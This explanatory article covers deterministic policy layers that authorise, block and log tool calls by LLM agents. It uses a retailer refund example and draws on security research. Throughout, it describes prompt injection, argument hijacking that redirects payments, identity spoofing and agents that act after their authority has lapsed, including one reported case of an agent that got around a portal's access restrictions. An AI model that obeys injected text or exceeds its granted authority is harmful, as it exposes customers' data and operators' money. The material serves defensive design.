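# Fail-safe design for AI agents that use tools: blocking or correcting actions that cannot be authorised or logged

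## What a fail-safe layer around an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as looking up an order or paying a refund, and other software carries them out. The model requests each action through a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. A fail-safe layer, or *policy layer*, is an ordinary program that sits between the model and those functions and decides whether each call runs, and in what form. No language model takes part in these decisions, so they are *deterministic*, meaning that the same call under the same rules and recorded state always gets the same answer. The layer keeps the agent within the authority it was given and holds back actions that would leave no record. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance, calls a deterministic policy outside the model the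 dominant defence pattern for LLM agents.

This invented example is used throughout. A retailer runs a support agent with two tools: `find_orders(customer, from_date)` returns a customer's orders since a given date, and `issue_refund(order, amount)` sends money back. Customer C-17 has logged in and opened a chat. For this chat, the agent may read C-17's orders from the last 12 months and refund up to €100 per order without staff approval. Those limits are the agent's *scope*, meaning the data and operations it may use for this user and this task.

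### The agent loop

The software that runs the model, usually called the host, first puts a description of each tool in the model's input. Customer C-17 then writes that a kettle bought in March has stopped working. The model can only produce text, and here it produces a tool call, `find_orders` with the arguments C-17 and 1 March. The host reads the call, runs the database query and appends the result to the model's input. The model runs again on the longer input, and the process repeats until it produces an answer for the customer instead of another tool call.

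The model never touches the database. Nothing happens in the retailer's systems until the host acts on the model's text, so a policy layer can intervene before then. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, places the authorization decision at this point, for reads as well as writes.

The fail-safe layer has to decide whether an action is allowed, because the systems behind the tools usually can't. The support agent serves every customer, so the host's database password gives access to every customer's orders. When a query for customer C-18's orders arrives with that password, the database returns them, whoever asked the agent for them. Security engineers call it the confused deputy problem when an intermediary uses its own broad authority for a requester who has no right to the result. Surapani and colleagues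 write that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform this action for this person.

### Why an instruction in a prompt cannot enforce a limit

A simpler alternative is to write the limits into the prompt: "Only look up orders of the current customer. Never refund more than €100." This is easy to add and often works. But the model receives the instruction as text, in the same input as C-17's messages and whatever the database returns. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for coding agents, attributes this weakness to the lack of any systematic separation between instructions and data. If a delivery note contains the words "manager has approved a refund of €400", the model may treat them as information, as an order or as noise. Better training and wording can make the €400 refund less likely, but they can't make it impossible.

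An agent can fail without an attacker, for example by misreading a date or an amount. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) documents models breaking written policies, sometimes silently. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt-based defences as a best-effort heuristic, with no formal guarantee that the agent will comply.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks limits by what can break them. A *prompt-only* limit fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides the instruction. A *code-checked* limit, such as a line that rejects any amount above 100, fails only if the check has a bug. A *capability-bound* limit does not fail, because the agent lacks the means to break it. For example, an agent without a refund tool cannot pay refunds. The retailer wants the agent to pay refunds, so it needs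 a code check for the €100 limit.

The same researchers examined 496 call sites, places where a program calls a model and acts on the reply, in 40 popular open-source agent systems. Of the limits placed in prompts, 67% were only requests to the model. Although about 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met everything the researchers expected of them. One system, Codewhale, checked that a model's reply contained Python code and then ran it without checking whether anyone had approved running it. The 5.3% figure depends on LLM agents' reconstruction of what each site ought to check, which was backed by human reviewers. The runtime tests are harder to dispute. The researchers triggered 38 of the underlying faults, and a small code fix that enforced the missing limit stopped all 38.

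A check written in code enforces the same limits when the model changes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports attacks on two small open models behind a deterministic monitor. Of 156 attacks, 2 succeeded against one model and 12 against the other, all in a single task where the attacker falsified the content of an action that the policy permitted. The success rate depended on the model, while the policy determined which kind of attack could succeed. For the retailer, this means that a manipulated model might still refund €90 for a working kettle but cannot refund €400, provided the check is correct and every refund passes through it.

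### The reference monitor

The design is much older than language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of the panel that studied the problem. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run his own programs. A barrier around the machine would not stop him, so the panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference by any program to another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson drew the list as a table, credited to Graham and Denning, with users and programs down the side, resources along the top and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

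Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

He then checked a real system against the requirements. The hardware of a Honeywell machine confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it broke the second requirement by suspending that check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf, for instance during input and output. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

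In an agent, the model takes the place of the user's untrusted program. The design does not depend on the model behaving well, whether or not anyone believes it is malicious. The check must be small enough to analyse completely, so a second language model makes a poor monitor, however well it scores, because no one can analyse it completely. The system must also always invoke the check, a requirement engineers now call complete mediation, and whether it does depends on where the layer sits.

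One of the omissions Anderson also listed is that a reference monitor relies on something else to establish who the user is. The retailer's layer must therefore take the identity "C-17" from the login, never from the conversation. Otherwise, a customer could get at C-18's orders by typing "I am C-18".

Engineers commonly build the monitor as two components. The *decision component* receives the tool call, the rules and the relevant facts, and returns a verdict without touching any tool. The *enforcement component* intercepts the call, waits for the verdict and runs the tool only if the verdict permits it. Palumbo and colleagues divide their system FORGE this way, and they note that the system must then intercept each action before it has an outside effect and supply the rules with true facts. Even a flawless refund rule can fail if some route to the payment service skips the enforcement component,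 or if the order table lists C-18's order under C-17. The division also lets the retailer test a new rule against thousands of old calls without moving any money.

### Fail-safe defaults and failing closed

"Fail-safe" covers two design decisions that people often run together. One concerns a call that no rule mentions, the other a check that breaks.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the name *fail-safe defaults* to a principle they credit to E. Glaser: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, the system refuses any access that nobody has explicitly permitted. They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something illegitimate, which may go unnoticed in normal use.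 Suppose a developer gives the support agent a third tool, `export_orders`, and forgets to write a rule for it. With a list of permissions, the tool doesn't work and the developer hears about it the same day, whereas with a list of prohibitions, it works for everyone and nobody has a reason to complain.

The choice of default matters because allowing only listed actions also blocks useful ones that nobody thought to list. FORGE lets a rule that denies an action override a rule that allows it, and if neither applies, it uses the default the operator set for that deployment. For two tools with known purposes, as at the retailer, the list of permitted actions is short and the case for using one is strong.

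Even if the rules are correct, the program that evaluates them may crash or lose its connection to the order table. The check *fails closed* if the action then stops, and *fails open* if the action runs. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers designs that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available ones. According to the entry, designers typically do this to "fail functional" and so save on administration and support. In its example, a network switch whose address table overflows starts sending traffic to every connection, including an eavesdropper's. Such faults persist because the system still appears to work.

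The remedy is to give a broken check the same path through the program as a refusal, advice that STIG Viewer's *V 68459* (2019) reproduces from a set of security requirements. In outline:

```
def handle(call, session):
    try:
        verdict = decide(call, session)   # ends with: return "block"
    except Exception:
        verdict = "block"                 # the check broke
    if verdict == "allow":
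        return run(call)
    return refuse(call)
```

The last line of `decide` provides the fail-safe default by blocking any call that no rule has allowed. The `except` branch makes the layer fail closed by blocking the call if a check raises an exception. The comparison with "allow" is important because `if verdict != "block"` would run the refund even if the verdict were empty or misspelt. A check that hangs raises no exception, so a real version also needs to refuse the call after a time limit.

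A system can have either property without the other. If the retailer's agent has a strict list of permissions but its `except` branch returns "allow", it is limited to permitted actions only until the rules service goes down, and then it can refund €5,000. An agent with a list of prohibitions and a strict `except` branch stops in every outage but leaks data through `export_orders` when the service is running.

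### When stopping is not the safe state

Both decisions assume that not acting is safe, which is sometimes false. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes between systems that *fail safe* and systems that *fail secure*. A system that fails safe prevents damage to data, property and life, but its security may be compromised. A system that fails secure stays secure but may cause damage. For example, an electric lock on a fire exit should fail safe by opening in a power cut, while a vault lock should fail secure by staying shut. Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe" default is closer to what NIST calls fail secure.

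The conflict between halting and finishing a task can be sharp for a machine in the physical world. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a study of robots under LLM control, describes an attacker who feeds a robot false warnings to keep it from moving. If the robot is carrying medicine to a nurse, a layer that halts the robot whenever an action is in doubt would help the attacker stop the delivery.

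A support agent is an easier case because one of its two kinds of mistake is easier to repair than the other. The retailer can pay a wrongly refused refund the next day, with an apology, but it cannot undo the disclosure once C-17 has read C-18's order history. Stopping is therefore the right state for both of the retailer's tools before an action has begun.

Stopping an action that is already under way may not prevent its effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports faults in current agent frameworks in which a tool's effect arrived after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. In another fault, an action before a resume point ran twice. A host that stops during a refund may therefore still have paid it, and a careless retry would then pay it again. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that blocking unsafe individual actions does not by itself make the whole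 task end safely. If the agent has already promised C-17 the money and the layer then blocks the refund, a person has to take over the conversation.

Stopping everything is seldom necessary. NIST's *fail soft* entry describes ending only the affected, non-essential functions, so the retailer could keep order look-ups running while the payment rules are unavailable. NIST's control SC-24, *Fail in Known State*, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, requires each organisation to define in advance the state a component will enter for each type of failure. The retailer would therefore write down, before an outage, how each tool should behave during one.

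### One refund, from request to reply

The first tool call has found C-17's kettle: order O-481, €40, bought in March. The model now emits `issue_refund("O-481", 40)`.

1. **Check.** The enforcement component holds the call. The decision component looks up O-481 in the retailer's own order table, confirms that it belongs to the customer who logged in, and adds the €40 to any earlier refunds on the order. The total is below €100, so the verdict is "allow".
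2. **Intent record.** The layer writes an *audit record*, a structured entry kept where the agent cannot alter it, which shows the request, the decision and the authority behind it. Then it waits for the storage system to confirm that the record is *durable*: it will survive the failures that the design has named, such as a process crash or the loss of one disk.
3. **Execution.** The layer calls the payment service, with a password that the model never sees.
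4. **Outcome record.** The service reports success, and the layer stores a second audit record with the result.
5. **Reply.** The layer returns the result to the model, which tells C-17 that the money is on its way.

A policy layer handles two problems, the first of which is a call made without authority. If the model asks for C-18's orders, the layer *blocks* the call, so it has no effect. If the model asks for C-17's orders since 2021, the layer can instead *narrow* the request to the last 12 months.

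The second case is a call without a record. The €40 refund is within scope, but the storage system is full and never confirms the intent record. The layer then *suppresses* the refund, meaning it blocks an action that it would otherwise have permitted. This is harder to defend to the customer, who is denied a rightful refund, at least for today, because a disk is full. But without the record, the retailer could not later show who had authorised the payment, or identify the bad refunds if the rules turned out to be wrong. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine in autumn 2026 argues that a policy layer should both make and record the authorisation decision. It describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June and read non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, heard of it twelve weeks later, on 10 September. The article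 attributes the risk to agent activity that comes to light too slowly, not to a failed log, so the parallel is loose, but an action that leaves no record may never come to light.

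## Putting the check on every path to a tool

The kettle refund passed through the policy layer because the host sent it there. Complete mediation means checking every access this way, even if it comes from a trusted program, was approved earlier or takes an unusual route. Surapani and colleagues contrast this with giving the agent a broad credential at the start and treating everything it does afterwards as permitted.

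The retailer has ways to send money outside the agent's two tools. A nightly script calls the payment service, and staff issue refunds through the provider's web dashboard. These routes are harmless while the agent can't reach them. If a developer later adds a tool that runs Python code, the agent can reach every service that the machine running the code can reach, and `issue_refund` becomes one of several ways for the agent to send money.

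Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, study agents that can act through many routes: screens, command lines, programming interfaces, scripts and tool servers. In their opening example, an agent is allowed to grant read access to one code repository. A guard checks changes made through the graphical dialog, but a command-line instruction can change the same stored permissions without going through that guard.

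Their remedy starts with an inventory that lists, for each route, where the agent's action enters, which checkpoint it crosses and where its effect becomes permanent, which they call the *sink*. A program then verifies that every listed route crosses a checkpoint. Their reference version has 60 routes, for 12 kinds of effect through five interfaces. When they damaged the inventory in 24 ways, for instance by omitting a route, the program rejected every damaged version.

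The proofs depend on the inventory matching the real system, and checking the inventory cannot reveal a route that nobody listed. The retailer therefore also needs to make unlisted routes useless, and whether it can do so depends on who holds the passwords.

### Three positions for the check

The check can sit inside the agent's software, between the agent and its tools, or in the tools themselves.

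| Position | Information available | What bypasses it | What happens when it crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent's software | The full tool call, the login session and the conversation | Code that contacts a tool without using the hooked library | The agent often crashes too, but a host that swallows the error may run the call unchecked |
| Gateway between agent and tools | The full tool call, plus whatever identity the host passes on | A direct connection to a tool, or a tool server that nobody registered | Nothing runs if the gateway is the only route, and every agent behind it stops |
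| The tool or database itself | The exact operation and the current data, but often not the customer or the task | A second copy of the data, or an administrator account exempt from the check | The operation fails with it, if both belong to one transaction |

A hook is the quickest check to install and has the most context. But it runs in the same process as the software it checks, so anything that can alter that process can remove the hook. This is a serious weakness if the agent can run code in that process, but a minor one if the agent only produces text for a host to read.

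A gateway runs as a separate program. In April 2026, Microsoft released one called the Agent Governance Toolkit for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP defines how an agent discovers and calls a tool but has no step where a policy decides whether the call may run. The toolkit adds that step, with written rules that allow a call, deny it or send it for approval. In Microsoft's own benchmarks, evaluating typical rules took less than a millisecond. The toolkit also scans tool descriptions before the model receives them, because a malicious tool server can hide instructions there.

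Microsoft supports the case for a gateway with an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. With safety rules only in the prompt, the violation rate was 26.67%, which Microsoft describes as more than one in four adversarial scenarios. This is evidence against relying on prompts, but it would support a hook as much as a gateway. Microsoft also acknowledges that the toolkit judges calls one at a time, so it does not recognise a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls, and that it only partially covers unregistered tool servers.

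A check in the database applies to every request that reaches it, whatever the route, including requests from the nightly script. However, the retailer's database can't identify which customer is chatting unless the layer supplies that fact in a form the agent can't forge. Some tools also enforce their own rules, which makes it harder to measure what the layer contributes.

For the retailer, a gateway is the sensible place for the main check, with a small final check in the database for facts that can change at the last moment. However, a gateway outage stops every support chat from using its tools. A second copy of the gateway reduces that risk, but both copies must use the same record of earlier refunds, or each could approve €100 for the same order.

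### Who holds the passwords and who the customer is

An agent that holds the password to the payment service can bypass the gateway. A bug, an injected instruction or a developer's shortcut can cause it to call the service directly, and the service will accept the call. The retailer therefore gives the payment and database passwords only to the gateway and sets the network so that only the gateway can connect to those services. The services then refuse direct connections from the agent, even by a route that nobody had listed. The agent holds only a credential for the gateway, which lets it submit requests for the gateway to check.

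The gateway's own credentials should still be narrow. If the payment provider offers a key that can issue refunds but not withdraw funds, the gateway should use that one, because a fault in the gateway could allow any action its keys permit.

National cyber agencies give similar advice. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agentic AI with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026) contains the official text. It recommends never granting an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether a simpler process would do the job.

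Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes the guidance's call for "centralized policy decision points for each action", which fits a gateway better than separate checks in each agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK agency's summary recommends using temporary credentials rather than long-lived ones and revoking elevated access once a task ends.

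Taken literally, the advice on low-risk tasks would rule out the retailer's agent, because it handles personal data in order histories and money in refunds. A narrow scope lowers the risk but does not make the data less sensitive. The retailer should treat the deployment as a departure from the guidance and be able to justify it.

The model writes the `customer` argument of `find_orders`, so the rule that the customer's identity comes from the login also applies to tool arguments. Zhu and Wang assume an attacker who controls the agent and can change any identifier in its requests, so their design takes the actor's identity from an authenticated source.

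At the retailer, the web server creates a signed session token when C-17 logs in. The host sends the token to the gateway alongside each tool call, outside the text that the model reads or writes. The gateway verifies the signature and compares the two identities:

```
def check_customer(call, token):
    user = verify(token)                   # from the login
    if call.args["customer"] != user.id:   # from the model
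        return "block"
    return "continue"                      # the other rules follow
```

A tool without a `customer` argument would be safer still, with the gateway filling in the identity. The retailer keeps the argument because a mismatch is a useful warning that the model has made a mistake or that someone is manipulating it.

### AEGIS, from interception to decision

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a working system that combines two of the positions. A hook in the agent's software catches the call, and a separate gateway decides whether it can proceed.

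To intercept tool calls, a developer adds two lines of code to the agent's program, which install a hook in the libraries it uses to contact a model. The hook supports 14 agent frameworks. When the model's response contains a tool call, the hook sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway and pauses the program until the gateway replies.

A tool call's arguments can contain lists within lists, and an attacker can hide a harmful string deep inside them. The gateway extracts every string down to 32 levels, up to 10,000 strings. If it has to stop early, it flags the call as suspicious.

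The gateway scans the strings in the arguments for 22 patterns in seven categories, including personal data, database commands hidden in input, and paths to password files. The content of the arguments takes precedence over the tool's name, so naming a destructive tool `read_notes` does not disguise it.

Finally, the gateway checks the call against policies written in JSON Schema, a format for specifying which fields and values data may contain. It blocks calls that violate a policy and allows other calls if their risk is low or medium. If the risk is high or critical, the agent pauses until a person decides. AEGIS records every decision in a log protected by signatures and a hash chain, which make later changes detectable.

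Yuan and colleagues assembled 48 attacks from documented techniques, and AEGIS blocked all of them. The search found harmful strings at levels 9 and 20, while one at level 50 triggered the limit. Blocking all 48 attacks mainly confirms that the patterns match the techniques they target. The suite contains 11 database injections and 11 prompt injections but has no category for leaks of personal data, which worry the retailer most. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, blocking them all would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

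The test on harmless calls is a better guide to daily use. AEGIS wrongly blocked 6 of 500 such calls, or 1.2%. All six were valid database queries that used "OR" in a condition, which resembles a common injection attack. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools. An agent that writes its own queries would have this problem more often than one with two fixed tools.

Over 1,000 calls, AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 ms, and no more than 23.1 ms for 99% of calls. The paper's latency chart gives slightly different values, with a median of 8.1 ms. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a customer would not notice the added delay. The measurements come from a local installation, and a gateway elsewhere on a network would add travel time.

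AEGIS does not protect against calls made outside the instrumented client, such as a direct request to a tool. Its hook intercepts only calls made through that client, so improving the gateway's decisions would not help. If only the gateway held the tools' passwords, a direct request would fail.

For the retailer, scanning for attacks also can't replace rules that check the session and the order table. The call `find_orders("C-18", "2026-01-01")` looks like an ordinary request, even though it is made on behalf of the wrong customer. A schema could cap a refund at €100, but the arguments of `issue_refund("O-481", 40)` don't show who placed the order or how much the retailer has already refunded.

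### When the executed call differs from the checked one

The gateway approves text that other programs must still interpret before anything happens. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this for shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to operate a computer. A command passes through five *hops*: the host packages it, a wrapper passes it to the shell, the shell interprets it, the operating system hands it to the target program, and that program interprets it again. Any hop can change the command. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which looks for a variable named `test` instead of printing the word "test".

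The researchers replayed 47,828 shell calls from the everyday work of six developers on Windows, using substitute programs that reported what each step received without executing the command. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls containing code, escape sequences or long text. Calls without such content arrived intact, so the changed calls were about 3% of all its Bash calls. Of the calls in which the tool altered backslashes, 80.7% ran the wrong action without reporting an error.

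The cause was how the software launched the commands. On Linux, commands passed to the shell as a single argument arrived unchanged, including all 161,214 calls in one set from outside developers. The study measured accidents, but the same mechanism could help an attacker who finds a command that looks harmless to the gateway and means something else two hops later.

Yang and colleagues built a repair called INTACT, which identifies the hop that changes a command and sends the command through a channel that this hop does not interpret, such as a file. If no such channel exists, INTACT refuses the call. In a test with 30 deliberately introduced faults, the usual fix of adding more quotation marks repaired only 3, whereas INTACT repaired 17 and refused the calls affected by the other 13. On the researchers' benchmark, it recovered 79.2% of the failures that involved a changed call. During the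 developers' normal work, it rerouted all 227 calls that would have changed, adding a median of 4 ms to each.

Yang and colleagues require the permission rules to judge the original call before it is repaired. After the repair, the command may only run a temporary file, which gives the rules very little information.

The retailer has no shell tool, so most of these faults can't occur. But a similar fault can occur if two programs read the same message differently. Suppose the model outputs `{"order": "O-481", "amount": 40, "amount": 400}`. When two fields have the same name, some programs keep the first and others the last, so the gateway could approve €40 while the payment service pays €400. The gateway should read the message once, reject duplicate fields and build a new request from the values it checked. For the database, it should send a fixed query and pass the values as separate parameters,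 so that the database never interprets a customer's text as a command.

### When authority lapses before the effect

Even an unchanged call can become unauthorised while it waits. Suppose C-17 returns two faulty items from another order, O-502, and the model requests two refunds of €60 in one message. If the gateway checks both requests before paying either, it calculates earlier refunds as €0 each time and allows both payments. The retailer then pays €120, which exceeds the €100 limit. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

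Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a similar case in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. Five models each put two changes to a support ticket in one message, and both changes were approved for version 7 of the ticket. The first change produced version 8, so the second approval no longer applied. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, still executed the second change in all five cases.

Santos-Grueiro requires that, when an effect becomes permanent, the approval is still current and covers that exact effect, every required earlier step has happened, and nobody has cancelled the path that led to it. A review of 17 published security advisories for agent products found approvals that did not cover what the product executed. In five advisories, something changed after the approval. In one of those, OpenClaw still accepted the approval of a script whose content had since changed. Thirteen of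 the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that the fault occurs but not how common it is.

Models often fail to notice when approval is withdrawn or a relevant fact changes midway through a task. In 36 runs per model, the owner of a resource made one of these changes without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With an explicit notice, those counts fell to 1 and 0. Notices clearly help, but an approval can lapse after the model has read its last message.

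A late check can still miss most unauthorised actions. Santos-Grueiro ran 12 unauthorised cases across three systems. With no defence, all 12 went through. Rechecking the resource just before the change still let nine through, partly because authority could lapse between the recheck and the change. None went through when the sink checked the full conditions and made the change as one indivisible step. Adding Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate (first called CommitGuard), left the count at zero. In this test, the indivisible step provided the protection, while the monitor refused some calls earlier and identified missing evidence.

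The retailer can get the same protection for its €100 limit from one database command, run before each payment:

```
UPDATE refund_totals
SET total = total + 60
WHERE order_id = 'O-502' AND customer = 'C-17'
  AND total + 60 <= 100;
```

The database tests the condition and changes the total in a single operation. The first refund changes one row and proceeds. When the second runs, the total is already €60, so it changes no rows and the gateway refuses it. If the payment for the first refund then fails, the retailer has to release the reserved amount.

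This works because a single database holds both the limit and the total. A manager's permission for the agent to issue refunds might be stored in another service, and the manager could withdraw it after the update but before the payment. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro uses a *reservation*, a short-lived permit for one exact effect. The approval service issues it, and the sink uses it up in the same step as the change. In tests, the whole procedure took a median of 47 to 57 ms, depending on the machines. A reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the permission first, so a shorter lifetime gives tighter control but makes slow requests fail. The payment provider would also have to support such permits. Otherwise, the retailer can shorten the time between checking the permission and making the payment, but can't eliminate it.

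Zhu and Wang add the route to what a permit covers. Each ticket names one route, one effect and the state of the resource, and the sink verifies all three again before acting. If an agent obtains a ticket for the graphical interface and presents it on the command line, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to apply again. Tickets are tied to one route because two routes can fill in missing details differently. At the retailer, the staff dashboard might refund one item by default and the payment interface the whole order, so a manager's approval in the dashboard should not authorise the agent's call. In 168 tests of the final verification, the outcome matched what Zhu and Wang had specified, but the tests used a reference model, not a system in daily use.

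## Writing rules that a program can decide

The database command that capped refunds on O-502 worked because checking "no more than €100 per order" only requires comparing two numbers. Most written policies are vaguer. Suppose the retailer's staff handbook reads: "Support may look up a customer's recent orders and refund faulty goods up to €100 per order. Don't let anyone run up a large total in one day." A person can follow these rules, but a program can't until someone defines "recent", "faulty" and "a large total".

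A program can decide whether to allow each operation by checking who is acting, which data the call touches and under what circumstances it may run.

| | `find_orders` | `issue_refund` | Where the layer gets the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The logged-in customer | The logged-in customer | Session token |
| Data | That customer's orders | One of that customer's orders | Order table |
| Circumstances | Start date within the last 12 months | At most €100 per order and €150 per customer per day, counting earlier refunds | The layer's clock and stored totals |

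"A large total" has become €150, a figure somebody at the retailer had to choose. "Faulty" is gone because no table records whether a kettle works, so the layer can't check it. The retailer has to accept that some customers will get refunds for working kettles, and the two caps limit how much that costs.

The `decide` function that the earlier outline called now looks like this:

```
def decide(call, session):
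    user = session.customer              # from the login
    args = call.args                     # from the model

    if call.tool == "find_orders":
        if (args["customer"] == user
                and args["from_date"] >= today() - months(12)):
            return "allow"

    if call.tool == "issue_refund":
        order = orders.get(args["order"])    # unknown order: error
        if (order.customer == user
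                and args["amount"] > 0
                and refunded(order) + args["amount"] <= 100
                and refunded_today(user) + args["amount"] <= 150):
            return "allow"

    return "block"                       # no rule allowed the call
```

Any other call reaches the default on the last line, and an unknown order number raises an error, which the surrounding code treats as a block. The condition `amount > 0` is easy to forget, but without it a "refund" of −€100 would lower both totals and allow another €100 in refunds later. This code blocks a look-up that reaches back too far, although the layer could narrow it instead.

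To enforce the daily cap, the layer has to keep a running total of each customer's refunds for the day. If C-17 has already received €90 for one order and €50 for another today, the €40 kettle refund fails, though it would have passed before those refunds. The retailer has to decide when a day begins, and the layer must read the date from its own clock, never from the conversation. As with the per-order total, the layer has to check and update the daily total in a single indivisible step, and both totals should change together or not at all.

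### Policy languages

Rules like these can live in ordinary code. Many organisations prefer a policy language, which keeps the rules in separate files that auditors can read and developers can change without touching the rest of the program. Two common ones are Cedar, which Amazon developed, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project. In Cedar, the refund rule looks roughly like this:

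```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
    resource.customer == principal &&
    context.amount > 0 &&
    context.order_total + context.amount <= 100 &&
    context.day_total + context.amount <= 150
};
```

In Cedar, the principal is whoever acts, the resource is the order, and the context holds the circumstances of the request. Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. A Rego program, by contrast, reads a structured document describing the request and returns whatever its author has defined, so the author normally writes the default explicitly, as `default allow := false`.

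A Cedar rule doesn't store earlier refunds, so the layer has to look up both totals and pass them in. If those totals are wrong, the decision can be wrong too. Cedar skips any rule whose evaluation fails and reports the error alongside its decision. Skipping a broken `permit` is harmless, but skipping a broken `forbid` can let a call through, so the layer should block the call whenever Cedar reports an error.

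Some rules depend on what influenced a call, not on the call alone. Palumbo and colleagues write FORGE's rules in Datalog, a logic language that began as a way to query databases. In their example, an agent reads a vendor's document containing a hidden instruction, then opens a confidential file, then tries to email someone outside the company. One rule stops it:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
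```

Action `a` is denied if it sends something outside, depends on untrusted input and depends on sensitive data. FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which later ones, and further rules pass the "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels along this graph through any number of intermediate messages. Datalog suits this because its rules can refer to themselves, and evaluating them on a finite set of facts always finishes and gives a single result. FORGE can also translate a policy from plain English into Datalog. Someone should still read the translation, because FORGE's guarantee doesn't cover a policy that permits the wrong thing.

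### One policy in three forms

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) wrote the same policy as logic rules, as ordinary Python and as a prompt for an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Each version received the same structured facts about the tools and the task. The choice of language made no difference in this test, as all three versions correctly decided all 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps.

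Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score mainly confirms that each version does what they meant it to do. Their results with parts of the policy removed are more informative, because they show that what the rules covered mattered more than the language they were written in. One scenario combines a database tool with a client for GitHub, a site where developers manage projects. Each tool is harmless by itself, but together they can send customer records to an outside service. Without its rules about combinations, the Python version decided all 12 single-call cases correctly but only 4 of the 8 longer ones. The model, without explicit rules in its prompt, fell to 15 of 20, with four false blocks and one miss.

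The same system also vets tools before an agent may use them. Ravindran and Deochake tested it on 16 tools, half of them malicious variants of real ones. Given each tool's description, system calls and observed effects, the logic rules rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. Adding source code analysis caught a seventh malicious tool, but the rules then also rejected two harmless ones. One was a terminal controller, which needs powers that look alarming in code to do its legitimate job. Because the rules are deterministic, they will reject it every time.

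The logic solver's running time was negligible. Most of the effort went into choosing the vocabulary, writing the exceptions and checking the results, and a company that adopts a policy language should plan for that work.

### Permissions for exact values and a number of uses

The retailer's refund rule lets the agent choose any of C-17's orders and any amount under the caps. This allows an attack that *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls within-tool hijacking, in which the attacker keeps the expected tool and changes only an argument. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, but planted text persuades it to pay the $100 to Mallory instead. A list of permitted tools can't distinguish the two payments because both use the same tool.

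ToolFence issues narrower permissions for each task. A permission names a tool and its kind of effect, limits the number of uses, and sets one of three conditions on each argument:

- The value must match one fixed before the task starts, from the user's authenticated request or a trusted record.
- The value must appear in a particular field that a named tool returned during this session.
- The agent may choose the value, because nothing sensitive depends on it.

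For the kettle, such a permission might read:

```
issue_refund
    order:  returned by find_orders in this chat
    amount: 40, from the order table
    uses:   1
```

Before each call, a deterministic program compares the actual arguments with the permission and, in the same step, reserves one use of that permission. It marks the use as consumed when success is confirmed and restores it if there is proof that nothing happened. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved, so a lost reply from the payment service can't lead to a second refund.

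Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with and without its value checks on a benchmark that plants hostile text in tool results and in the agent's memory. Attacks on a Llama 3.3 agent succeeded 45.4% of the time with no defence, 5.1% with all of ToolFence, and 24.0% with ToolFence minus the value checks. Removing the checks barely changed the share of tasks completed under attack, which went from 44.3% to 45.0%.

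In another test, Li and colleagues added the restrictions one at a time and counted how many of 285 unauthorised calls still passed. Checking the tool alone stopped 31. Checking where the values came from stopped 23 more, checking the stage of the task another 113, and limiting the number of uses another 113. All 227 legitimate calls passed at every level. The last two figures are large partly because they deliberately added calls made at the wrong stage and calls that repeated permissions that had already been used up.

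All five calls that still passed came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence allowed them because the number did come from the user, and checking where a value came from can't help once someone has deceived the user.

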